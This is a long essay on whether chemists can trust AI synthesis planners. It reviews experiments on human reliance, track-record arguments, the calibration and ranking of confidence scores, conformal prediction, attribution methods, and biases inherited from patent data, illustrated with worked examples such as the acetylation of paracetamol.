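In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answer was to be right after seeing the question, the answer and the model's explanation. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then changed the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, an estimate based on the probabilities it assigned to its answers. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

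This result is encouraging, but it depends on the model's internal confidence being informative. If the model assigns a high probability to the wrong isomer of paracetamol, matching its wording to that probability will produce a confidently worded mistake.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the effect of hedging by having 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically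 significant. In this experiment, lower trust accompanied better decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lost trust is the problem to solve.

Kim and a different group of colleagues followed this with *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 participants. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In synthesis planning, the explanation for an incorrect plan may often contain no contradiction, for example when the model misreads a drawing but reasons consistently from it.

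The ChemCrow study hints that chemists might be harder to sway. Bran and colleagues had both the four chemists and GPT-4, in the role of a teacher, grade the answers. GPT-4 gave higher grades to the answers from GPT-4 alone, which were more fluent and looked more complete. The chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers, and close inspection exposed false statements in the fluent ones. But the four chemists' task was to look for faults. A chemist skimming a 30-step route on a busy afternoon may behave more like the participants in the other experiments.

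All three experiments on the public changed the text that participants read, not their access to the real decision pathway, so they don't test the survey's claim. They do suggest that the claim describes only one possible outcome. A bare score from an opaque model may well make chemists trust it less. An equally opaque model that writes two fluent paragraphs about lone pairs may win more trust than it deserves, because readers mistake the paragraphs for the decision pathway. In both cases, the unclear pathway weakens chemists' grounds for trust, but they may feel either more or less trust as a result.

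### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Some philosophers think the demand for a clear pathway is misplaced. Alex John London (2019) argues this for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They were justified because they had evidence that the treatments worked. Many other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of its output.

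Much of this carries over to chemistry, where people often use a catalyst for years before they agree on how it works. *The Chemical Imitation Game* (Moro, 2026) describes halicin, a compound that a machine-learning model proposed as an antibiotic. The model had found a statistical correlation between the compound's features and antibacterial activity, and no antibiotic of that structural class was known. Researchers could test halicin without knowing how the model had arrived at its proposal. They found that it worked, and they also studied its mechanism.

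Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) give a more general version in *Grounds for Trust*, which is about computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. Under their position, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: formal checks of the software and its fit to measured data, tests of whether results survive small changes in the assumptions, the history of its successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. Because computational reliabilism asks for more than a past record, it is harder to dismiss than the slogan "it has worked so far". Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) later applied the idea to medical AI.

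The usual reply is that a track record is evidence only about cases like those it includes. Aspirin is the same molecule for every patient, so a trial tests the same drug that later patients will take. A synthesis planner, however, produces a different proposal each time, and chemists most want help with molecules that nobody has made.

Even for familiar chemistry, a planner's track record provides limited evidence about long routes. Suppose a planner has proposed 50 acetylations of simple amines and all 50 worked. The usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. If steps failed independently at that rate, only about one in six 30-step routes would have no failures. The calculation also assumes that the next step resembles the first 50. If the next amine has bulky groups shielding the nitrogen, the 50 successes may be weak evidence that the reaction will work.

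The ChemCrow results show that a system's record on easy cases can be very misleading. GPT-4 alone did better than ChemCrow on well-known targets, including paracetamol and the insect repellent DEET, probably because it had memorised their syntheses. ChemCrow did better on less familiar and more complex tasks. A laboratory that had tested both systems only on textbook compounds would have picked the wrong one for its research.

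For each target, the A-Lab's software looked for similar materials in the literature and borrowed their ingredients. These recipes were more likely to succeed when the known material closely resembled the target. Mirza and colleagues found that language models did not do worse on questions about more complex molecules. They suggest that the models may have been relying on how close a molecule was to their training data, with little reasoning about its structure. If so, a chemist would need to know how far a new molecule is from the training data, which a tally of past successes doesn't include.

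Newer models have weakened this reply but not refuted it. In Anthropic's blind tests, Claude models could plan routes to unpublished targets, but they used familiar reactions for most of those targets. Moro leaves open whether models that design molecules can explore new chemistry or are sophisticated interpolators of what chemists already know.

A model's track record can also go out of date. Bran and colleagues name poor reproducibility as a weakness of their evaluation, because researchers have little control over closed models that companies offer over the internet. When a company replaces a model, the track record describes only the old version. The new version may be better on average but still fail on a reaction that the old one handled well.

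London's proposal already allows for some of this, since he would restrict medical AI to the specific tasks on which it has been validated. In synthesis, chemists could then rely on the planner without an explanation for routine steps with many recorded outcomes, but not for the hindered amine until the planner had a record on hindered amines. A chemist who wanted an explanation would ask whether the model takes the shielding into account. Both approaches could begin with the same experiment, testing the planner on a series of amines with increasingly crowded nitrogens, including some whose products are already known, to see where its predictions go wrong.

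## What does a model's confidence score tell a chemist?

A chemist deciding whether to run a step needs to know the probability that the step is right. Many planning tools print a number beside each step that looks like this probability. Some tools take the number from the network's calculations, some ask the model to state it, and some compare several answers. A score of 90% can therefore mean quite different things depending on the method.

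### The probability of a string

Confidence scores for reaction prediction go back mainly to the Molecular Transformer, which Schwaller, Laino and colleagues introduced in *Molecular Transformer* (2018). Some of the same researchers had already reported scores alongside an earlier model's predictions. With the new model, they tested whether the score could distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

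As the model writes the SMILES string of the product, *y*, from that of the starting materials, *x*, it gives a probability to the token at each position *t*. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the score:

P(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | earlier tokens, x)

Paracetamol's string, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, has 18 characters. Suppose each is one token, and the model gives a probability of 0.90 to the `N` after `CC(=O)`, where it has to choose between nitrogen and oxygen, and 0.99 to each of the other 17. The score is 0.90 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.76. More than half of the lost confidence comes from the 17 characters that involve no difficult chemistry.

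The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates these probabilities, but the user needs access to them, and companies that sell general models over the internet do not always provide it. The score also falls as molecules get bigger. If each token has a probability of 0.99, an 18-token product scores 0.83 and a 100-token product scores 0.37, even if the reaction is the same. The score also applies to only one spelling of the molecule, so if the model might equally write `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1`, the probability is split between two strings for the same molecule. Training on one standard spelling largely prevents this.

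In *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis*, Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues (2025) adjust for length by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the square root of the number of tokens. They also compare the probability of the intended reaction with the total probability of reactions at competing sites. The comparison is closer to what the chemist wants to know about paracetamol, because it directly compares reaction at nitrogen with reaction at oxygen.

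On a standard test set of 40,000 reactions, the Molecular Transformer's top prediction matched the recorded product 88.6% of the time when the input did not distinguish reactants from solvents and catalysts. Its confidence score had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen correct prediction had an 89% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

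The paper's abstract describes this result as a score that is "89% accurate in terms of classifying whether a prediction is correct". This wording is easy to misread because the 0.89 is an AUROC, which measures only how well the score ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. As plain accuracy, 89% would be only slightly better than a program that declared every prediction correct, which would be right 88.6% of the time on this test. The paper's title calls the model "uncertainty-calibrated", but an AUROC doesn't show whether predictions with a score of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten.

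The researchers also found that label smoothing, a small change to training that discourages a network from becoming nearly certain of any token, stopped the confidence score from separating good predictions from bad ones. They therefore trained their models without it, even though it raised accuracy from 87.28% to 87.44% on one set of reactions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the model that was less useful to a chemist.

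### Calibration and ranking

To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in bin *k* and N is the total. Suppose a planner has proposed 100 steps and a laboratory has tried them all.

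| Average confidence | Steps | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.30 × 0 = 0 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.095, so confidence is off by 9.5 percentage points on average. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors. The planner is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the bottom one. The top bin matters more to the chemist because it contains the steps she is most likely to run without checking.

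If the planner printed 71% beside every step, its ECE would be zero, because 71 of the 100 steps were right. But the score would not help her find the 29 wrong ones, and its AUROC would be 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of example to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. If every step in the table is assigned its bin's average confidence, the original planner's AUROC is about 0.64. Halving all its scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the steps would stay in the same order, but would raise the ECE to about 0.33.

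Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. It combines calibration and ranking, which can hide a trade-off between them. For example, the original planner and the one that always prints 71% both score 0.206. *CALIBER* (2026) reports all three measures because confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures.

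The property a chemist needs depends on her decision. If she has time to check only five steps of a route, she can use a good ranking to pick the right five, even if every percentage is wrong. She needs calibration to judge whether a late step clears the 95% needed to justify its cost.

### Asking the model for a percentage

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a general language model is to ask for one. In its chemistry tests, *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) adds a line to the prompt asking for a confidence level between 0.0 and 1.0. The model then writes a number, such as 0.8, after its answer. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and it need not match the probabilities inside the network.

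On ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions compiled by Mirza and colleagues, GPT-4 gave high confidence ratings to its wrong answers about chemical safety. Tharwani and colleagues take ChemBench as evidence that reliability depends on calibration and must be judged separately for each subject.

Newer measurements on general questions are mixed. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and were right on 79% of questions. Stated confidence tracked the probability of being right more closely in reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before answering. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that, for models trained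 to follow instructions, stated confidence did not correlate with accuracy on scientific questions. Those models nearly always gave one of a few high numbers, so their scores were little use for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right.

*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) sorted the wording of small models' reasoning into high, moderate and low confidence, on tasks that included planning syntheses. Higher confidence was associated with a higher share of valid SMILES strings. This is only mildly reassuring, because software can already check validity, and a valid string can still represent the wrong molecule, such as an isomer of paracetamol instead of paracetamol itself.

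*Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test of seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each prompt contained between 30 and 1,000 molecules with measured values of some property, such as how a compound divides between an oily solvent and water. The model had to predict the value for a new molecule and give a margin of error that should include the measured value about 68% of the time.

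The researchers checked whether wider margins went with larger errors. On a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering, the models mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and the highest value on data they had not memorised was 0.46. Conventional statistical methods scored about the same, although the models' predictions were often more accurate. With 30 examples of the oil-and-water property, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had about half the error of TabPFN, a strong conventional method (0.60 against 1.17). So a model can predict a property much more accurately than a conventional method without its margins being a better guide to which predictions are bad.

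The study also included a published solubility dataset that most of the models had memorised. On that dataset, the correlation rose to about 0.4 to 0.6, and the models stated narrower margins for molecules whose values they could recall. A laboratory that tests a score on well-known reactions may therefore overestimate how well it works. Busch and colleagues did not assess calibration, and predicting a property differs from predicting a reaction. Still, the scores ranked predictions about molecules only weakly, which is a reason to expect no better for routes until someone measures it.

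### Agreement among samples and among models

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so repeated samples can differ. Wang and colleagues scored single steps by the share of samples that agreed. This works without access to the model's probabilities, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. Estimates from small samples are also imprecise. If seven of ten answers put the acetyl group on the nitrogen, the share over many more samples could plausibly lie between 35% and 93%.

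*Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether agreement among a model's repeated answers predicts correctness, using 100 reactions and taking between 3 and 20 answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.99. However, most of the models' predictions were wrong. The correct ones may have been mostly easy, familiar cases, which agreement could readily separate from wrong answers that varied. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes that vary and more that repeat the same wrong answer, which agreement cannot detect.

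The researchers also tested the models with different SMILES strings for the same input molecules, and the models did much worse. This is a useful extra check because an answer that changes when 4-aminophenol is rewritten as `Oc1ccc(N)cc1` depends partly on how the molecule is written, even if the model gives the same answer every time for the original string.

Developers can also build an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Schwaller and colleagues combined two Molecular Transformers from independent training runs. Accuracy rose from 90.4% to 91.0%, but training took twice as long and processing the test set took 32 minutes instead of 20.

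Ensembles can be good at flagging unfamiliar inputs, because models with different starting weights often make similar predictions where the training data constrain them and different predictions elsewhere. *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles* (2025) found this in models that predict molecules' energies. Their predictions were similar for methane but varied widely for silicon tetrachloride, which contains elements missing from the training data.

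A hindered amine is a harder case, because it contains only familiar elements and a familiar reactive group. Five networks trained on the same patents may all put the acetyl group on the shielded nitrogen. Using models from different companies helps less than it might seem to. *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025) found that no model was best at every reaction class, but all of them consistently failed on a few classes with little data. A chemist will still see disagreement if the models give different wrong answers, but if they give the same one, their agreement will look like strong support.

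Sadowski and colleagues at Molecule.one tried to make the errors differ by combining three different kinds of scorer. One uses sequence probability, another is a network trained to distinguish recorded reactions from artificial failures, and the third counts similar reactions in a database. The three scorers rarely all passed the same bad reaction when tested on over 4,500 proposed reactions that chemists with doctorates had labelled.

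The chemists also graded complete routes to 32 new drug-like molecules, giving each route the grade of its worst step. RetroChimera, which picks the best proposals from an ensemble of generators, returned a substantial number of routes with a nonsensical step. The system with the three scorers returned none. The sequence-probability scorer alone also returned none, but it left fewer good routes, so the main benefit of combining scorers in this test was keeping more good routes. No one ran the reactions, and finding no routes with a nonsensical step among at most 32 is compatible with a true rate of about 9%.

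### A set of answers with a stated coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a percentage. The user chooses a coverage, such as 95%, and the method sets a threshold from past cases so that the set contains the right answer at least that often.

Suppose a laboratory has 99 reactions with known products that the model did not see in training. For each reaction, software computes a misfit value for the true product, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The software then sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the 95th, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that value is 0.88, the set for a new reaction includes every product with a misfit of 0.88 or less, which means every product the model gives a probability of at least 0.12.

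For a simple amine, the set may contain one product. For 4-aminophenol, a model that gives the nitrogen product 0.80 and the oxygen product 0.15 returns both, so the chemist knows she has to tell the two isomers apart. The method takes little extra computation, but the laboratory needs reactions with known outcomes. Under a rule in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a 95% set has to include every possible answer if the laboratory has fewer than 19 such reactions.

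The method works even with a poor model, but the sets are larger. It does require new reactions to come from the same mixture as the reactions that set the threshold, and even then the guarantee holds only on average. If 90% of a laboratory's reactions are routine and their sets contain the right product 99% of the time, coverage on the other 10% can be as low as 59% and overall coverage will still be 95%. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) notes that without further assumptions the method can't guarantee coverage for a particular input, which is what a chemist assessing a single molecule needs.

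A program can't list every answer a language model might write, so in practice it builds the prediction set from the answers it has sampled. According to *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), earlier methods ignored answers that never came up, so they could not deliver higher coverage than the model's few samples achieved. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) raises a second problem, which is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Software can convert every product's SMILES string to a standard spelling, but a written procedure has no standard form, so it is much harder to decide whether the set contains the right one.

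### From one step to a whole route

If each step of a route has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a ten-step route has about a 60% chance of being entirely right (0.95¹⁰), and a thirty-step route has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰). A chemist who sees 95% beside every step could easily overlook how much lower the chance is for the whole route.

Calibration errors also compound over a route. If steps marked 95% are right only 90% of the time, the ten-step route's chance of success drops from 60% to 35%, and the thirty-step route's from 21% to 4%. Schwaller and colleagues suggest using the scores to put the riskiest steps first, so that a route that is going to fail does so before much work has gone into it. This only requires the scores to rank the steps well by risk, although the chemistry often determines the order.

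Errors in a route are seldom fully independent. The same reaction may appear three times, or several steps may depend on one protecting group staying in place. The 60% figure assumes independence, and the scores don't show whether that assumption holds. The route would have a 95% chance of success if a single hidden cause made all ten steps succeed or fail together, but only 50% if no two steps ever failed together. When one step fails because the model has misjudged a type of reaction, the chemist should lower her estimate for every later step of that type.

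Shared errors are most damaging when a chemist is relying on a backup route. If three routes each have a 60% chance of working, and those chances are independent, there is about a 94% chance that at least one works. If all three depend on the same doubtful ring closure, and that is their only serious risk, the chance stays close to the 60% for a single route.

*Retro-fallback* (2023) builds this into the search. It uses a joint probability distribution, which can include correlations, to model which reactions might work and which molecules might be for sale. From this it computes the chance that at least one plan in a collection succeeds. Tian, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Retro-prob*, also search for the plans most likely to succeed, and report better plans in less time than Retro-fallback on a standard benchmark. Such planners can combine probabilities correctly, but they can't fix inaccurate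 probabilities in their input. If the model misread the target at the start, the route will end in the wrong molecule even if 95% confidence is justified for every step.

### Common in patents or likely to work?

Most public reaction data come from patents. A model trained on them estimates which product a patent would name, given that somebody ran the reaction and wrote it up. But a chemist wants to know what, if anything, will form in her flask. Sadowski and colleagues describe sequence probability as a measure of how closely a reaction resembles the training set, so she can use it as she would use precedent.

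A model could give the SMILES string for isoamyl acetate a very high probability even when the plan runs the reaction in water and yields hardly any of it, because isoamyl acetate is the product people report from acetic acid and isoamyl alcohol. The score would fairly summarize the records, but it would mislead a chemist about to run the reaction.

The records also have gaps. In *CompleteRXN*, Vogel, Noordsij and colleagues (2026) examined USPTO, the widely used collection of reactions from United States patents, and found that only about 4.8% of its entries have the same atoms on both sides. By-products are the most common omission, and the average entry lacks 8.9 atoms. Some entries are wrong. Schwaller and colleagues looked at six reactions their model had apparently got wrong and found that one recorded product lacked a carbon atom. A test against such records can count a correct prediction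 as an error or credit a model for reproducing a mistake.

Models that learn from both successful and failed reactions can come closer to estimating how likely a reaction is to work. *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* tested such estimates in the laboratory on a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins a nitrogen atom to an aromatic ring. The researchers took 11 pairs of starting materials that had failed before, used a specialist model to rank 1,092 sets of conditions for each pair, and ran the top four. Of the 44 experiments, 27 gave a yield above 10%, and 10 of the 11 pairs worked at least once.

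This is better evidence than agreement with a patent. But six of the pairs had failed under only one set of conditions, so they may not have been especially difficult. 10% is also a low threshold for a step in a long route. The researchers ran only the top-ranked conditions, so the experiment can't show whether low-ranked ones would have done worse.

A chemist has to check what a reaction model's confidence score measures. *Global reactivity models are impactful in industrial synthesis applications* defines confidence as 2 × |*x* − 0.5|, where *x* is the model's prediction of success on a scale from 0 to 1. A reaction with *x* = 0.95 has a confidence of 0.9, and so does one with *x* = 0.05, which the model predicts will fail.

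### Unfamiliar chemistry

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence scores match its accuracy on a particular collection of reactions. A model that is right about 90% of the routine amide formations it scores at 90% may have badly wrong scores for hindered amines. If hindered amines make up one reaction in a thousand, those wrong scores will barely change the overall calibration error.

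Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, measured how much a model's accuracy depends on having seen similar reactions in training. They trained models similar to the Molecular Transformer on patent reactions. When they split the reactions randomly between training and testing, the top prediction was right 65% of the time. Patents often contain many near-identical reactions, so a random split puts reactions very similar to the test ones in the training set. Keeping all the reactions from each patent on the same side of the split lowered accuracy to 58%, and doing the same for each author lowered it to 55%.

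Accuracy dropped much more on newly discovered reactions. A model trained on reactions up to 1996, including one Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, predicted 5.2% of later examples correctly. Models with later cut-off dates were trained on many more examples and predicted over 60% correctly.

In another test, the researchers removed all reactions between esters and Grignard reagents, which add carbon groups to a molecule, from the training data. These reagents often add to an ester twice, but the model had mostly seen them add once. It correctly predicted 4.5% of the double additions, compared with 91.1% for a model whose training data included 1,000 reactions of this class. When the researchers fed its first product back in as a starting material, it got 49.7% right. It had learned much of the chemistry but not where the reaction stops. A chemist reading its original answer would see a valid molecule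 that forms partway through the reaction.

Bradshaw and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. A model would remain calibrated if its confidence scores fell along with its accuracy. The training objective doesn't ensure this, because it rewards probabilities that fit the training reactions.

Confidence scores can be too high or too low on unfamiliar inputs. *MSQA* (2026) tested general models on questions about unfamiliar cultures, and most were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated over 90% confidence. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) found that models that compute energies of atoms and molecules were much worse calibrated outside their training domain, but the results pointed to underconfidence. A chemist therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed number of points whenever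 a molecule looks unusual.

A laboratory can recalibrate a score with its own results, and it learns most by testing the score on reactions run after the model's training data end. The industrial reactivity study checked its model's confidence scores this way, against a chronological benchmark from 2021. Bradshaw and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as the test reactions moved further past a model's cut-off date, so laboratories need to repeat the check.

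## Can a prediction be traced to atoms and training reactions?

A confidence score does not explain a prediction. A model that predicts paracetamol with 80% confidence may have compared the nitrogen with the oxygen, or it may have repeated the most common outcome in its training data. Attribution methods try to distinguish these cases by assigning shares of the prediction to parts of the input or to particular training examples.

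### A share for each atom

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, starts from a baseline, an input that carries no information, and moves in a straight line towards the real input. At each point on the way, software measures how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output, and then it adds up the effects:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here *x* is the real input, *x*′ is the baseline, *F* is the output and α runs from 0 to 1. The shares sum to F(x) − F(x′), so the method divides the whole change in the output among the parts of the input. Measuring the gradient only at the real input would miss much of their influence. When a model is nearly certain, its output is almost flat, so small changes even to the atoms that determined the prediction barely affect it.

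Explaining the probability of paracetamol alone is not very useful, because every atom matters and a model that dropped any one of them would write the wrong molecule. In *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021) therefore explain the difference, *F*, between the scores of two plausible products. If the model gives paracetamol 0.80 and the wrong isomer 0.15, *F* is 0.65.

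A toy version shows the arithmetic. Suppose only the nitrogen, *n*, and the hydroxyl oxygen, *o*, affect the difference, that each goes from 0 at the baseline to 1, and that F = n − o + 0.65no. With the nitrogen alone, *F* is 1. With the oxygen alone it is −1, and with both it is 0.65. On the straight path *n* and *o* both equal α, so

IG_N = ∫₀¹ (1 + 0.65α) dα = 1.325

IG_O = ∫₀¹ (−1 + 0.65α) dα = −0.675

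and the two add up to 0.65. A share does not forecast what would happen if the atom were missing. Without the nitrogen, *F* would fall by 1.65, which is more than the nitrogen's share.

If the model compares the two sites, a chemist should expect a large positive share on the nitrogen and a clearly negative one on the hydroxyl oxygen. The anhydride should matter less, since both products need it. If the oxygen's share is close to zero, the model may be repeating a pattern about amines without taking the alternative into account. A negative share shows only that the oxygen counted against paracetamol. That could happen because many phenols in the training data turn into esters, so it isn't evidence that the model takes lone pairs into account.

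In a real network, each token of the SMILES string becomes a list of numbers (256 in the Molecular Transformer), and the token's share is the sum of the shares of those numbers. Kovács and colleagues used a row of full stops as the baseline because a full stop carries no chemical information of its own. A different baseline could give different shares, and the points between the baseline and the real input are numerical blends that don't correspond to any molecule.

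Kovács and colleagues also add up the shares of each ring, branch and reagent, and compare each total with what an even division would give. The input `Nc1ccc(O)cc1.CC(=O)OC(C)=O` has 26 characters, so dividing 0.65 evenly gives each character 0.025. Only groups well above that level count as important.

### The right product for the wrong reason

Kovács and colleagues trained a Molecular Transformer on 377,419 patent reactions and examined its predictions for three textbook reactions. Most usefully, they followed the attribution shares with tests that could prove their interpretation wrong.

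The model did well on epoxidation, which turns a carbon–carbon double bond into a three-membered ring containing an oxygen atom. If a molecule has two double bonds, the one with more carbon groups attached usually reacts faster. In the example, the model gave the correct product a score of 0.43, only 0.025 higher than the wrong one. The two methyl groups responsible for the preference received clearly positive shares, but the shares on the rest of the molecule were hard to interpret. The model also chose correctly in two further reactions from the literature, one of them with an oxidant that appears only 14 times in the training data. Kovács and colleagues take this to confirm that the model was right for the right reason. Two more correct choices are weak support for that, because random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

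The result was different for Friedel–Crafts acylation, which attaches an acyl group, such as acetyl, to a carbon of a benzene ring. A group already on the ring directs the acyl group either to the opposite carbon (para) or to a carbon two places away (meta). Fluorine directs it to para, and the model correctly predicted the para product in an example with fluorine. But the fluorine's share of the prediction was tiny, and the reagent's was much larger.

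If the model was ignoring the fluorine, replacing it should not change the prediction. Kovács and colleagues replaced it with meta-directing groups, and the model still predicted para. In one example, the meta-directing group had a negative share, which correctly favoured meta, but the model still predicted the wrong product, so a chemist who looked only at the shares would have been falsely reassured.

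The training data contain so few meta products that a model can score 98% on these reactions by always predicting the para product. Kovács and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner for cues.

They then built artificial training sets with para and meta products in ratios of 1:1, 9:1 and 100:1, and tested the resulting models on 177 reactions of each kind. Models trained on the 1:1 set soon predicted the two products equally often, so the network's design did not cause the bias. At 9:1, the bias shrank with longer training but did not disappear. At 100:1, which is closest to the patent data, the models never learned to predict a meta product. That set contained only 30 meta reactions, made from three starting compounds, so the scarcity of meta examples may have contributed to the failure as well as the imbalance.

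The shares in this study were most useful for raising suspicions, which the swapped groups and the artificial data then proved. *An explainability framework for deep learning on chemical reactions* (2023) describes a similar use for a model that predicts which enzymes catalyse a reaction. It draws the explanations directly onto the reaction diagram so that the people who maintain the data can check them for bias.

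### Looking up the training reactions

Integrated gradients could not explain the prediction for the third reaction, the Diels–Alder reaction. This reaction joins a molecule with two neighbouring double bonds to one with a single double bond to form a six-membered ring. The Molecular Transformer gave the real products a probability of zero and predicted something obviously wrong, so there was no difference in score to divide up.

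Kovács and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data instead. They averaged the network's internal numbers over all the tokens in the input, which gives one list of 256 numbers, **u**, for the whole reaction. Each training reaction has a list **v** of its own, and its similarity to the new reaction is

score(u, v) = 1 / (1 + ‖u − v‖)

where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the lists. Identical lists score 1. Of the three training reactions nearest to the Diels–Alder example, one was a faulty record and the other two formed carbon–carbon bonds by another reaction altogether. A search of the whole database for the Diels–Alder pattern then found seven examples. That is a diagnosis a chemist can act on, because it gives her a reason to distrust the model on every Diels–Alder step.

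The nearest training reactions are those the network represents most similarly, but that similarity doesn't prove that they produced the prediction. The direct test is to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changes. When Bradshaw and colleagues did this with all reactions between esters and Grignard reagents, accuracy on the double additions collapsed. Retraining a large model for each prediction is impractical. Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal without retraining, but the estimates can be poor for deep networks.

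Kovács and colleagues also used the data to question the model's reported accuracy. They compared molecules by Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. When they split the patent reactions randomly in half, 78% of the test reactions had a product with a similarity above 0.5 to some product in the training half. Much of this overlap arises because medicinal chemists often make long series of near-identical molecules.

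The corrected split keeps any reaction out of the test set if its product is too similar to a training product. Kovács and colleagues tried it on two models:

| Test set | Molecular Transformer | WLDN5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Similarity to training products below 0.6 | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| Similarity to training products below 0.4 | 74.6% | 69.3% |

The new procedure also raised the number of distinct reaction patterns in the test set from about 3,000 to about 4,900, so the test set probably contains more rare chemistry as well as fewer near-copies. The rare chemistry may account for some of the drop.

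The second model, WLDN5, represents molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds. Its developers, Coley and colleagues, had argued in *A graph-convolutional neural network model for the prediction of chemical reactivity* that it showed neural networks need not be black boxes, because it considered reaction partners and reagents much as a human would. On the corrected split, it lost about as much accuracy as the Molecular Transformer. A model can have a readable rationale and still depend heavily on having seen a similar molecule.

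### Where a solvent recommendation comes from

The same kind of bias affects reaction conditions. Helen Sneddon of the University of York and Maarten Dobbelaere analysed over 1.3 million patented reactions and found that more than 60% of the solvents used in recent ones were hazardous. In the newspaper China Science Daily, 王 (2026, *“绿色”努力后，化学家仍难以摆脱危险溶剂*) reports that the share of reactions using a hazardous solvent rose from about 60% in 1976 to over 70% in 2016. When regulations restricted one toxic solvent, chemists often switched to another hazardous one.

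The records come from the same United States patents that many reaction models learn from. Sneddon and Dobbelaere studied the patents, not the output of any planner, so their warning about AI tools is a prediction. It is reasonable and may understate the problem. Suppose that 60% of the recorded reactions of some type use dichloromethane, a common solvent with health risks, and 40% use ethyl acetate, a safer one. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly and returns the most likely solvent will recommend dichloromethane every time. The para products crowded out the meta ones in the same way.

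Showing a chemist the nearest training reactions would not expose this. She would see several patents that used dichloromethane successfully, which would seem to support the prediction. To recognise a habit, she needs to know how often dichloromethane is used across the whole reaction type and have some evidence about whether the alternative works. The patents provide little evidence about the alternative because they leave out failures.

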